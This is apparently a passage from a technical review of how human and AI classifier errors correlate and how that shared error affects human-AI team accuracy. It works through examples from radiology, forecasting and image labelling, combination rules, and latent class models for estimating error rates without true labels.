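The generators that fooled people more often also tended to fool the models. If human and model errors were independent among images from the same generator, the differences between generators would still produce a φ of about 0.25 between one person's judgement and an average model's on the synthetic images. If about a fifth of the 999 images were real, including them would lower this to about 0.20, because the models never mistook a real photograph for a synthetic one. Differences between generators could therefore account for more than half of the reported correlation.

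Grouping the images by subject gives a different pattern from grouping them by generator. People were least accurate on receipts and lists (60.8%), where Gemini-3-Flash did best (90.0%). Many people judged real receipts to be fake because of creases and warping. Grouping by subject could therefore make human and model errors look complementary.

Tan and colleagues also compared the majority verdicts of people and models. Both were wrong on 15.2% of images, only the models on 18.8%, and only the people on 10.4%. If both were right on the remaining 55.6%, φ is 0.31 and the odds ratio is 4.3. These figures are approximate because the remainder may include tied votes. The study collected about six human judgements per real photograph but, on average, fewer than two per synthetic image. For most synthetic images, a lapse by one participant therefore counts as much as an error that everyone would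 make, which tends to lower the correlation.

### Forecasts

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on two data sets. ForecastBench contained 7,383 human forecasts on questions from prediction markets and time series. The second data set contained predictions of the effects found in 43 social-science survey experiments from the TESS programme. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on TESS.

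Byun and Wilder tried several prompts to make the model's errors less like human ones. They hoped for negative correlations because, in their theory, these let a person benefit from a model without knowing exactly how good it is.

| Instruction to the model | ForecastBench | TESS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecast | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Predict and correct human errors | 0.995 | 0.175 |
| Take a contrarian view | 0.498 | −0.338 |
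| Depart from its own first reasoning | 0.966 | 0.213 |
| Depart from the human's reasoning | 0.985 | – |
| Use restricted information | 0.967 | – |

Most prompts barely changed the correlation between human and model errors, though asking the model to correct human errors on ForecastBench made it slightly stronger. Only the contrarian prompt had a large effect, and it made the correlation negative only on TESS. Making a model's errors less like a person's can make it either more or less accurate. The contrarian prompt raised the model's mean squared error on TESS from 0.0285 to 0.0351 but lowered it on ForecastBench from 0.451 to 0.216.

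These correlations measure the size and direction of each error, so they are not values of φ. They can also be high because two forecasts of the same event are compared with the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters answer yes-or-no questions by choosing 45% or 55% at random, independently of each other, and half the answers turn out to be yes. If the error is the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0, both forecasts are about 0.5 too low whenever the answer is yes and about 0.5 too high whenever it is no, so their errors have a correlation of 0.99. If a forecast instead counts as wrong when it is on the wrong side of 50%, each forecaster is wrong half the time and φ is zero.

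Much of the ForecastBench figure may therefore come from outcomes that neither people nor models could predict. The TESS figure, 0.216, is smaller and also uncertain. If each of the 43 experiments contributed one independent comparison, the 95% interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.49. More than one comparison per experiment could narrow it.

### More accurate models

Far more data is available on pairs of language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers 349 models that answered 12,032 questions on one leaderboard and 71 models that answered 14,042 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong options, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

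On questions that both models got wrong, more accurate models gave the same answer more often, even when they came from different companies. This does not mean that they had a higher joint error rate, because the measure doesn't count how often both were wrong. Mistakes in the answer key could contribute to the matches, since two accurate models may both give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

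It is less clear whether improving a model also makes its errors more like people's. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs had a higher κ with people on silhouettes but a lower κ on the photographs. κ showed no significant trend for line drawings or for pictures that combined shape and texture. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a model's successor will have the same φ.

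### Simulated people

Recording a person's answer to every case is expensive, so researchers often simulate the person by drawing answers from a confusion matrix. The simulated answers mislabel photographs of terriers as often as people do, but every terrier photograph has the same chance of being mislabeled.

For example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 terrier photographs are blurred. People mislabel 80% of the blurred ones and 25% of the others, while the model mislabels 90% and 20%. If their errors are independent within each group, real and simulated people compare as follows:

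| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong | 360 | 360 |
| Model wrong | 340 | 340 |
| Both wrong | 184 | 122 |
| Only the person wrong | 176 | 238 |
| φ | 0.27 | 0 |

The confusion matrix is exact, but the simulation removes a third of the joint errors. It also overstates by 35% the number of photographs on which the model could correct the person. A larger sample of human answers would not help, because the joint errors are lost when the simulation averages over the photographs in a class.

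Amin and colleagues simulated people this way in their experiment on the WoofNette image benchmark, and they do not mention letting the probabilities vary between images of the same class. But they did estimate human confidence for each image in the full data set, using a network trained on the agreement among 4,644 answers that a pilot study had collected for 500 images.

This combination breaks the link between confidence and accuracy within a class. A simulated person may be unsure about a blurred image of a terrier and confident about a sharp one, but is equally likely to mislabel either. The experiment can show how the proposed system behaves if people err in this way, but it can't show whether people actually err in this way.

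The knee-scan study simulated its AI, which creates a similar problem. The simulated errors may not fall on the scans that a trained classifier would find hard, so the study's φ of 0.04 is weak evidence about real classifiers.

A simulation can preserve the dependence between human and model errors if it draws each simulated human answer from the answers people gave for the same image. WoofNette's pilot study has about nine answers for each of its 500 images. CIFAR-10H, the set of small photographs that Kerrigan and colleagues used, has about 50 answers for each of its 10,000 images.

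## What shared errors do to the team's error

When a person and a classifier judge the same cases, the team needs a rule for combining their answers into one decision. A senior radiologist may settle disagreements, a screening programme may recall every patient whom either reader flags, or a formula may weigh the two answers. Shared errors usually raise the team's error rate, but under some rules they make no difference, and under others they lower it.

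### Settling disagreements

Suppose the hospital accepts any answer on which the radiologist and the classifier agree, and sends every disagreement to a senior colleague, the arbiter. With two possible answers, the team errs either because both were wrong, so the arbiter never saw the scan, or because they disagreed and the arbiter chose the wrong answer. If the arbiter errs on a share *a* of the disagreements,

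team error = q + d·a.

The table applies this to the radiologist who errs on 10% of scans and the classifier that errs on 15%, with an arbiter who errs on 10% of disagreements.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong (q) | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Disagreements (d) | 22% | 15% |
| Arbiter chooses wrongly | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| Team error | 3.7% | 6.5% |

Shared errors cut the arbiter's workload by a third but raise the team's error rate by three quarters. A hospital that tracked only referrals would think the team was doing better.

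A hospital without true labels would predict team error even less accurately. Applying the independence formula to the 15% disagreement rate, it would estimate a classifier error rate of 6.25% and a joint error rate of only 0.6%. It would then predict a team error of 2.1%, less than a third of the true figure.

Replacing d with e_H + e_M − 2q gives

team error = a(e_H + e_M) + (1 − 2a)q.

With this arbiter, each extra percentage point of joint error adds 0.8 points to the team's error. If the hospital settled disagreements by tossing a coin, a would be 0.5 and q would cancel out. The team's error would then be 12.5%, the average of the two error rates, regardless of the number of shared errors. Shared errors therefore add more to the team's error when the arbiter is better.

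Shared errors also raise the accuracy an arbiter needs to beat the radiologist working alone. The arbiter must be right on more than 61% of disagreements if errors are independent, and on more than 67% in the shared case. The scans that reach the arbiter are probably harder than average, so the arbiter's usual accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on these scans.

### The limit on any choice between two answers

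A rule that picks one of the two answers is wrong whenever both are wrong, so its accuracy is at most 1 − q. In the example, this limit is 98.5% with independent errors and 95% with shared ones. It applies to any number of possible answers, and to systems that learn which cases to leave to a person. Reaching the limit would require choosing correctly in every disagreement.

Teams may fall far short of this limit. For the knee scans, q was 5.4%, so the limit was 94.6%, only 0.7 points below the 95.3% expected if errors had been independent. The radiologists alone were right on 76.3% of readings and the AI on 80.2%. Nearly all the potential gain lay in choosing the correct answer on the 32.8% of readings where the two disagreed.

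*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that assign each case to either the person or the model. To choose well, such a system has to learn where each is more accurate. It cannot fully learn this, even in principle, if the person relies on information it cannot observe, such as knowledge from a long acquaintance with the patient.

An arbiter can beat the limit by giving an answer that neither the person nor the model gave. When there are more than two possible answers, the person and the model can both be wrong but disagree. Those cases reach the arbiter, who may find the right answer. Only joint errors in which both give the same answer are certain to pass unnoticed.

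### When either reader can raise the alarm

Many screening programmes treat a missed disease as worse than a false alarm, so they may recall a patient if either reader flags the scan. The team then misses a cancer only if both readers miss it. If each misses 30% of cancers independently, the team misses 9%. If their errors on the cancers have a correlation of 0.4, the team misses 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.174, or 17.4%.

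Shared errors have the opposite effect on healthy patients. The team raises a false alarm if either reader does, so a false alarm that both readers raise counts only once. The table assumes that 100 of 10,000 patients have cancer and that each reader flags 5% of the healthy patients.

| | One reader | Two readers, independent errors | Two readers, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 30 | 9 | 17.4 |
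| False alarms | 495 | 965 | 777 |

The second reader catches 21 more cancers if the two readers' errors are independent and fewer than 13 more if they are correlated, though with correlated errors the second reader also adds fewer false alarms. If the programme instead recalled patients only when both readers flagged them, shared errors would reduce missed cancers from 51 to about 43 and increase false alarms.

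The correlation in this calculation has to be measured on diseased cases alone. In the earlier example of injured and healthy knees, the radiologist and the classifier each missed 30% of injuries independently, but their errors over all scans had a correlation of 0.15. Applying that correlation to the injured knees would predict that both miss the same 12.2% of injuries, but the actual figure is 9%.

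### Reliance that depends on agreement

In the trust model of Amin and colleagues, a person ignores the AI when confident and follows it with some probability, called reliance, when unsure. Reliance equals one minus the rate at which the person and the AI disagree on the cases where the person is confident.

Let p be the share of cases on which the person is confident, h_a the person's error rate on those cases, and d_a the disagreement rate on them. On the unsure cases, let h_c be the person's error rate and m_c the AI's. Then

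team error = p·h_a + (1 − p)[(1 − d_a)·m_c + d_a·h_c].

Amin and colleagues omit the weights p and 1 − p from the formula, so the printed sum is not the team's error rate. The omission does not affect their choice of model, because 1 − p multiplies everything that the AI influences.

Joint errors on the confident cases enter the calculation through d_a. Suppose the person is confident on 60% of cases, and the error rates are again 10% for the person and 15% for the AI. If their errors are independent, the disagreement rate is 22% and reliance is 78%. With a joint error rate of 5%, disagreement falls to 15% and reliance rises to 85%. The last two columns of the table show the team's error.

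| Person's error, unsure cases | AI's error, unsure cases | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 15.8% | 15.2% |
| 20% | 40% | 20.2% | 20.8% |

In the top row, the AI is more accurate than the person on cases where the person is unsure, so shared errors lower the team's error by leading the person to follow the AI more. In the bottom row, following the AI more raises the team's error. If the AI repeated every answer the person was confident in, including the mistakes, the person would always follow it when unsure, and the team's error would be 14% in the top row and 22% in the bottom row.

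Shared errors on confident cases do not directly increase the team's error here, because the person ignores the AI on those cases. Correcting a confident mistake therefore does not help the team, and it lowers the person's trust in the AI. This is why Amin and colleagues pair their aligned model with the complementary one. In their image experiment, this pairing raised team accuracy by up to 9% compared with a standard AI, but the simulated people were built to follow the trust model. If real people sometimes accept a correction when they are confident, an AI that copies their mistakes does increase the team's error.

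Joint errors on the unsure cases do not appear in the formula because the person follows the AI at a fixed rate, whether or not its answer is right, so only the two error rates matter. Joint errors would matter if people could tell good advice from bad, because that ability can't help when both answers are wrong.

### Multiplying probabilities

A formula can replace the arbiter if the classifier reports a probability for each label. Kerrigan and colleagues multiply each label's probability by the probability that a person would have given the observed answer if that label were true, then rescale the products to add up to one. In one of their examples, a person looks at a distorted photograph of a bear and answers "dog", while the classifier gives "bear" a probability of 78%. The combined probability of "bear" is 74%, so the formula's answer is "bear".

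On CIFAR-10H, people erred on 4.62% of images, one classifier on 6.10%, and the combination of the two on 2.85%. On the distorted images of ImageNet-16H, people erred on 9.99%, a classifier on 11.1%, and the combination on 6.62%. The combination rule needed as few as ten labelled images to beat both the person and the classifier.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the two judgements are independent given the true label. Otherwise, the rule counts some of the evidence twice. Suppose half the knees in the running example are injured, the error rates are the same for both labels, and the classifier always reports 85% confidence. The table compares the rule's probabilities with the true ones.

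| | Rule's probability | True if errors are independent | True if errors are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree: their answer is right | 98.1% | 98.1% | 94.1% |
| They disagree: the radiologist is right | 61.4% | 61.4% | 66.7% |

With shared errors, 5.9% of the agreed answers are wrong, three times as many as the rule implies. A hospital that skipped further tests whenever the combined probability exceeded 98% would miss far more cases than it expected.

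Kerrigan and colleagues argue in the rule's defence that it can still choose the best label, and in this example it does. It accepts agreed answers and otherwise follows the radiologist, which is the best policy in both columns. But this leaves the team's error at 10%, the same as the radiologist's alone. Combining the two improves accuracy only when the classifier's confidence varies between cases, so that its label can override the person's where that confidence is especially high.

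When the classifier's confidence varies, dependence can change which label the rule should choose. The rule chooses the classifier's label over the radiologist's once the classifier's confidence passes 90%. Suppose that, at every level of confidence, the radiologist errs on 5.9% of the scans the classifier gets right and 33.3% of those it gets wrong, as in the shared-error example. The threshold should then be 91.9%. The rule chooses the wrong label only in the narrow band between these two thresholds, so dependence harms its labels much less than its probabilities.

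The classifier's confidence also has to be accurate. When Kerrigan and colleagues exaggerated a classifier's confidence without changing its labels, the team's error rate moved towards the classifier's. When they understated it, the rate moved towards the person's.

Better classifiers may violate the independence assumption more. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that Kerrigan and colleagues' rule preserves the accuracy of the classifier's probabilities under independence. They also prove that the combined probabilities become less accurate as the classifier approaches the best possible one. The best possible classifier's probabilities reflect exactly how ambiguous each image is, and people err more on ambiguous images. Its confidence therefore helps predict when the person will be wrong, but the rule doesn't use this information. Their experiments on ImageNet-16H are consistent with the proof.

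### Allowing for correlation

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) replaces the independence assumption with an estimated correlation. In its model, each judge has a hidden score for every label, which tends to be higher for the true one. A classifier's probabilities reveal its scores, while a person gives only a label and a confidence rating of low, medium or high. The latent correlation, ρ, measures how closely two judges' scores vary together once the true label is known.

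On distorted photographs, ρ was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. Mixed pairs therefore had the most independent evidence to combine.

A latent correlation is usually larger than the correlation between right-or-wrong outcomes. If normally distributed scores decide a two-way question and the error rates are 10% and 15%, a latent correlation ρ of 0.4 gives a joint error rate of about 3.6% and an error correlation φ of about 0.20.

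When two judges are equally able, the best combination of their evidence is √(2/(1 + ρ)) times as strong as one judge's evidence. The next table shows the effect for judges who are each right 80% of the time on a question with two possible answers.

| Latent correlation ρ | Gain in strength of evidence | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 84.3% |
| 0.7 | 8% | 81.9% |
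| 1 | 0% | 80.0% |

**Complementarity** usually means that a human-AI team is more accurate than either the human or the model alone. Steyvers and colleagues set a higher standard, under which the team must also beat a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. Given their approximate correlations, a classifier weaker than the person can meet this standard if its evidence is at least about 79% as strong as the person's. This fits their finding that pairing a person with AlexNet, the weak older network, did not always beat pairing two people.

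In this model, raising the correlation ρ can make the pair more accurate. This happens when one judge is so much weaker than the other that the ratio of their strengths is below ρ. The weak judge's score is then mostly noise that the strong judge shares, so subtracting it removes some of that noise from the strong judge's score. This requires knowing the correlation and having detailed scores, so an arbiter who sees only the two judges' labels cannot do it.

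### Is there a correlation above which teams cannot help?

Guo and colleagues claim in a theorem that a team can beat its best member only if the error correlation is below a threshold. Above it, no rule based on the two members' answers and confidence levels can succeed. For two agents who are each right 80% of the time, they put the threshold at 0.8. They also give a formula for the best accuracy a team can reach below the threshold.

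The accuracy formula cannot be right. For two independent agents with 80% accuracy, it gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.883 = 97.7%. Both agents are wrong on 4% of cases, so choosing between their answers cannot achieve more than 96% accuracy. Under the normal distributions that Guo and colleagues assume, the best use of both agents' evidence achieves 88.3%. The accuracy formula also fails near chance, where they say the threshold is exact. It gives 75% for two independent agents who are guessing, but a team that combines two guesses is right 50% of the time.

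The threshold formula is also wrong, because at 80% accuracy it gives 3.2 instead of the 0.8 in their explanation, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. The claim that improvement is impossible above the threshold also conflicts with the model of Steyvers and colleagues, in which two equally able judges benefit from being combined at any correlation below 1. If two agents with 80% accuracy have a latent correlation of 0.98, their error correlation is about 0.86, which is above the supposed threshold, but the best combination still reaches 80.1% accuracy.

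A gain of 0.1 points has little practical use, so the general advice to avoid highly correlated partners still holds. In Guo and colleagues' analysis of image data, pairs below their threshold gained 4.2% on average, while pairs above it gained a statistically insignificant 0.3%. These results support a gradual decline in benefit as correlation rises at least as well as they support a sharp limit.

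In a meta-analysis of 106 studies, only 30% of human-AI combinations beat their better member. Guo and colleagues use the threshold to suggest that most pairs are too correlated to do so. But Tan and colleagues found correlations of about 0.3 between people and models judging photographs, well below a threshold of 0.8, so correlation alone is an unlikely explanation. People also have to recognise which advice to take.

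### Counting shared evidence twice

A person who receives advice may treat agreement as independent confirmation even when both judgements rest on the same evidence. Economists call this correlation neglect. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Saurabh Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this worsens a person's estimate of an unknown quantity.

In their model, the person and the AI each average some of a common pool of clues. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Each source of information has a precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error: τ₀ for what the person knew beforehand, τ_H for the person's own clues and τ_A for the AI's. With T as the sum of the three, someone who ignores the overlap has an expected squared error of

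1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

Suppose the three precisions are 1, 4 and 2. Without advice, the person's expected squared error is 1/5, or 0.200. The table shows the error with advice.

| Overlap λ | Person ignores the overlap | Person allows for the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| 0.5 | 0.184 | 0.179 |
| 0.7 | 0.200 | 0.191 |
| 0.9 | 0.216 | 0.199 |
| 1 | 0.224 | 0.200 |

If a person ignores the overlap, the AI's advice increases their error once λ exceeds 0.7, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the errors in the person's and the AI's evidence. A person who accounts for the overlap never does worse with the advice than without it.

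An overlap of 0.5 raises the team's error from 0.143 to 0.184. About nine tenths of this increase comes from redundancy, because advice that repeats half of what the person knows adds less information. The rest comes from people neglecting the overlap, so training them to allow for it would remove only about a tenth of the increase.

A better AI can compensate for overlap. If λ is 0.8 and the other precisions stay the same, an AI with a precision below 3 increases the person's error. Between 3 and about 4.4, the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Above that, the AI does better without the person. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, it will eventually do better alone, but only if people keep ignoring the overlap. In their model, a person who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI alone.

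*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to questions with two possible answers and adds a measure of trust, which is how much weight people give the AI compared with what its evidence deserves. The paper tests the model on 2,199 responses from 315 online workers, who answered exam questions alone and then with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with the AI's help.

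The workers' main mistake was giving the AI too little weight, about 29% of what its evidence deserved. The estimated overlap was low, 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, so there was little evidence to count twice. Workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. When they disagreed with it, they followed it 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues estimate that a rule that followed it in 92% of those cases would have raised the workers' accuracy to 87.7%. The equivalent rule for Llama would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, perhaps because workers could spot flaws in its reasoning.

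These overlaps may not apply to radiology, where the doctor and the classifier look at the same image. Even within this study, overlap ranged from about 0.20 in mathematics to almost zero in moral reasoning. The estimates also rely on the workers' stated confidence. If that confidence varied less than their evidence warranted, the true overlap was higher.

Distrust can protect people from redundant advice. In the two-answer version, a weak AI harms someone who completely ignores the overlap only if λ exceeds one minus half their trust. This threshold is 0.5 at full trust and would be about 0.86 at the workers' level of trust.

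### Not knowing how good the model is

To combine their forecasts with a model's correctly, a person must know how accurate the model is, which disagreement does not reveal. Byun and Wilder ask when the person can still be certain to benefit from the model's forecasts. They assume that the person knows how the model's forecasts vary with their own, but knows only a minimum, δ, for the covariance between the model's forecasts and the truth. The person is certain to benefit if adding some multiple of the model's forecast to their own reduces the expected squared error in every case they consider possible.

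If human and model errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any positive δ is enough. If they may be positively correlated, a guaranteed gain exists exactly when

γ < δ × (variance of the human forecast given the truth) / (total variance of the human forecast),

where γ is the largest covariance between human and model errors that the person considers possible. More shared error therefore requires a better model, a noisier human forecast or both.

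When the person's own forecast is as accurate as their information allows, the condition simplifies to δ being greater than the covariance between the model's forecasts and the person's. This means the person must be sure that the model's forecasts covary more with the truth than with their own forecasts. They can measure the covariance between the two sets of forecasts without knowing any outcomes.

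For example, suppose the outcome has a variance of 1, the person's and the model's forecasts each have a variance of 0.5, and the covariance between the forecasts is 0.3. Alone, the person has an expected squared error of 0.5. If they know that the model's covariance with the outcome is 0.5, they can reduce this error to 0.42. If they know only that the covariance is at least 0.35, they can guarantee an error of at most 0.495. If it could be as low as 0.25, adding a positive multiple of the model's forecast to their own could increase their error, so they can't guarantee any improvement.

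Nalisnick and colleagues describe a related result by Peng and colleagues about predictors whose stated probabilities are accurate on average. Apart from trivial rules, such as always following the same predictor, no fixed rule for combining these predictors is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worst of them. Accurate probabilities alone do not show how the predictors' errors overlap.

Byun and Wilder also tried their cautious rule on real forecasts. On ForecastBench, where human and model errors were almost perfectly correlated, it left the best human-only squared error unchanged at 0.154. On the social-science experiments, it reduced the error from 0.00524 to 0.00510 with the model's ordinary forecasts and to 0.00490 with its contrarian ones. The contrarian forecasts were less accurate but helped more because their errors were negatively correlated with people's errors.

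## Modelling dependence when true labels are missing

Calculating a team's error requires a measure of how much human and model errors overlap, which normally comes from cases with true labels. Statisticians have long tried to do without such cases. A **latent class model** treats the true label as a hidden variable that influences the answers of every rater, whether a person, a classifier or a diagnostic test. The analyst looks for the error rates that best reproduce those answers. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, still the usual starting point, assumes that raters' answers are conditionally independent given the true label. Later models replace this assumption with others.

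### What can replace independence

The most direct replacement is one error covariance for each true class. The joint error rate is then h₁m₁ + c₁ among positive cases and h₀m₀ + c₀ among negative ones. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, credit Vacek (1985) with this approach and Dendukuri and Joseph (2001) with a Bayesian version. The approach assumes nothing about why errors coincide and requires only that each covariance stay within the limits set by the error rates. For example, if the radiologist and the classifier each miss 30% of injuries, c₁ can be at most 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21.

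Another option is a shared difficulty term. Each case gets a difficulty score, drawn from a normal distribution, that shifts every rater's chance of error. Once that score is fixed, the raters err independently. In one setting that Keddie and colleagues simulate, a test has a 65% chance of detecting infection in the median patient, but the chance ranges from 48% to 78% across the middle half of patients. A shared term needs few parameters, since one per true class can cover any number of raters. But it assumes that a single kind of difficulty affects all the raters in the same direction, which may be true of blurring but not of an artefact that misleads only the classifiers.

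A third way to model the dependence is the latent correlation ρ that Steyvers and colleagues use, which assumes that hidden, normally distributed scores determine the answers. If two raters report only labels, a separate ρ for each true class is another way of writing c₁ and c₀. Using ρ reduces the number of unknowns only if it is the same in both classes. A classifier's probabilities can also help, because they contain more information than its labels.

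Finally, the analyst can give each recorded group of cases its own error rates and assume that human and classifier errors are independent within each group. This requires a record of whatever makes the errors coincide, and each extra group adds more error rates to estimate.

### Counting what the data can fix

Data cannot determine more unknowns than they contain free proportions. Two raters who each give one of two answers can produce four combinations. The shares of these combinations add up to one, so only three are free. Even under conditional independence, there are five unknowns: the share of positive cases, and each rater's error rates on positive and negative cases. The table gives the same count for other designs.

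| Data | Free proportions | Unknowns under conditional independence | Unknowns with a covariance for each pair and true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters, one population | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Two raters, two populations | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Three raters, one population | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Four raters, one population | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| Five raters, one population | 31 | 11 | 31 |

The second row describes a design that Hui and Walter proposed in 1980. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) lists its three assumptions: the populations have different shares of positive cases, each rater has the same error rates in every population, and errors are independent given the true label.

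The method assumes that each rater has the same error rates in both populations, which is false when one population is harder to classify. If a hospital used scans from its portable and fixed scanners as the two populations, both raters would err more on the portable scans. This difference in difficulty would make their errors coincide and also cause the method to fail.

Dependence within the true classes also biases the estimates, and checking the model's fit does not reveal the bias. Suppose that 20% of knees are injured at one hospital and 80% at another, and that the radiologist and the classifier each err on 20% of injured knees and 20% of healthy ones. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each class, the method estimates that each has an error rate of 12.9% and that 25.8% of knees are injured at the first hospital and 74.2% at the second. These estimates are wrong, but they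 fit the answers from both hospitals exactly.

Adding hospitals does not solve this. With three hospitals, even the model with two covariances has nine unknowns and nine free proportions, but the correct and incorrect explanations still fit equally well. Both predict that the radiologist and the classifier disagree on 22.4% of scans at a third hospital where half the knees are injured. Under conditional independence, the analyst can work out what a population of only injured knees would look like, because the two raters' answers would be unrelated there. If their answers may be related even among injured knees, the analyst cannot use the data to tell that population from a mixed one. Having as many free proportions as unknowns is necessary for a unique answer but does not guarantee one.

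### The three-rater method

With three raters, the count balances at seven without a second population. The method is easiest to follow when errors are independent over all cases, not just given the label. For raters 1 and 2, the independence formula can then be written as

1 − 2d₁₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂),

where d₁₂ is their disagreement rate. The other two pairs give equations of the same form. Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include rater 1, and dividing by the equation for the remaining pair, leaves only rater 1's error rate:

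(1 − 2e₁)² = (1 − 2d₁₂)(1 − 2d₁₃) / (1 − 2d₂₃).

The square root can be positive or negative, so there are two solutions. In one, all three raters are better than chance, and in its mirror image all three are worse. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) solves the general problem, in which each rater's error rate may differ between the two labels. It uses only how often each of the eight combinations of answers occurred, and it also finds two mirror-image solutions.

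If errors are dependent, each pair's equation gains a term:

1 − 2d₁₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂) + 4c₁₂.

Suppose a person and two models each err on 20% of cases, and the person's errors are independent of both models'. The person disagrees with each model on 32% of cases. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their covariance is 0.08, and the models disagree with each other on only 16% of cases. The method estimates each model's error rate as 8.8% and the person's as 28.2%. The next table varies the correlation between the models' errors.

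| Correlation between the models' errors | Estimated error rate, each model | Estimated error rate, person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 17.4% | 22.4% |
| 0.3 | 12.9% | 25.8% |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 28.2% |
| 0.7 | 5.1% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 0% | 32.0% |

The method treats the models' extra agreement as evidence that they are accurate, and so attributes more of their disagreements with the person to human error. In the bottom row, the two models are effectively copies of each other, so the method estimates their error rate as zero and the person's as the rate at which the person disagrees with them. A hospital that relied on these estimates might replace a radiologist with models that are no more accurate.

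The person's errors may also be correlated with the models'. If the correlation is 0.3 between the person and each model and 0.75 between the models, close to what Tan and colleagues found, and the true error rates are still 20%, the method would estimate error rates of 19.9% for the person and 4.2% for each model. The estimate for the person is nearly correct only because the two kinds of dependence cancel out here. A hospital that checked only this estimate against the radiologist's known accuracy would wrongly conclude that the method worked.

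The model has seven unknowns and the data provide only seven free proportions, so the fit itself cannot test whether errors are independent. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues instead test whether the solution for the share of positive cases is a possible value. In a sample of 1,000 cases, that share must be a whole number of thousandths. When errors are dependent, the solution almost always contains a square root that does not simplify, so it cannot equal a whole number of thousandths. They acknowledge that the test has limited practical use, because errors in real samples are nearly always at least slightly correlated. The test can also miss strong dependence. If half the cases in the example are positive and every rater errs equally often on both labels, the solution is exactly one half, which passes the test.

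### Four raters and the wrong pair

Four raters provide 15 free proportions for estimating nine unknowns under conditional independence. Egami and Shin give the general surplus for J raters as 2^J − 2J − 2, which is six here. The analyst can use this surplus to check whether the independence model fits. The analyst can also add covariances for one pair of raters, but not for all six pairs, and so has to know which pair is dependent.

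The data may not show which pair it is. Add a second person to the example, who also errs on 20% of cases, independently of everyone else. The two models disagree on 16% of cases and every other pair on 32%. At least two explanations fit:

| | Models dependent | People dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, each model | 20% | 8.8% |
| Error rate, each person | 20% | 28.2% |
| Correlation between the models' errors | 0.5 | 0 |
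| Correlation between the people's errors | 0 | 0.21 |

If half the cases are positive and each rater errs equally often on positive and negative cases, the two explanations predict the same frequency for each of the 16 possible combinations of answers. Collecting more cases therefore cannot distinguish them, and the analyst has to use outside knowledge, such as the fact that the two models share training data.

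Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, found this confusion throughout a large simulation. They generated results for four diagnostic tests under 504 combinations of settings, with 1,000 data sets for each, and then fitted a model that assumed independence. In the simulated data, only tests 1 and 2 were dependent, and only among people with the disease.

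The model typically overestimated the sensitivity of tests 1 and 2. The median bias was 9.4 percentage points, and in the worst 2.5% of data sets it was about 40 points or more. The 95% intervals for these sensitivities contained the true value only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 participants, this fell to about 5% because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

Standard checks of overall fit detected a problem in 64.5% to 74.3% of data sets, but checks of individual pairs usually flagged the wrong tests. A common pairwise check compares the correlation between two tests' results with the correlation that the fitted model predicts. It flagged the dependent tests 1 and 2 in 12.1% of data sets, and the independent tests 3 and 4 in 64.9%. The check did worse when dependence was stronger, flagging the correct pair in 15.3% of data sets when the correlation was 0.5 and in 9.2% when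 it was 0.9.

Okkaoglu and colleagues explain why with an example in which all four tests are right 90% of the time. Independent tests would agree on 82% of people, but tests 1 and 2 are dependent and agree on 87%. The fitted model overestimates the accuracy of those two tests, which brings their predicted agreement to 86%, close to the true figure. It also underestimates the accuracy of tests 3 and 4, so it predicts that they agree on only 79% of people. They actually agree on 82%, so they appear to be the dependent pair.

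The check worked in some settings where the independent tests were much more accurate than the dependent ones. When tests 3 and 4 were right 90% of the time and tests 1 and 2 only 60%, the accuracy estimates were unbiased and the check always flagged the correct pair. A hospital could therefore use the check with more confidence to find dependence between two weak models if it also had two radiologists and some reason to believe that they were highly accurate and made independent errors.

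Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues propose another check for four raters, applying the three-rater method to each possible trio. They conjecture that if all four trios give the same estimates, the errors must be uncorrelated. That cannot be true in general, because every rater may respond to the same misleading feature.

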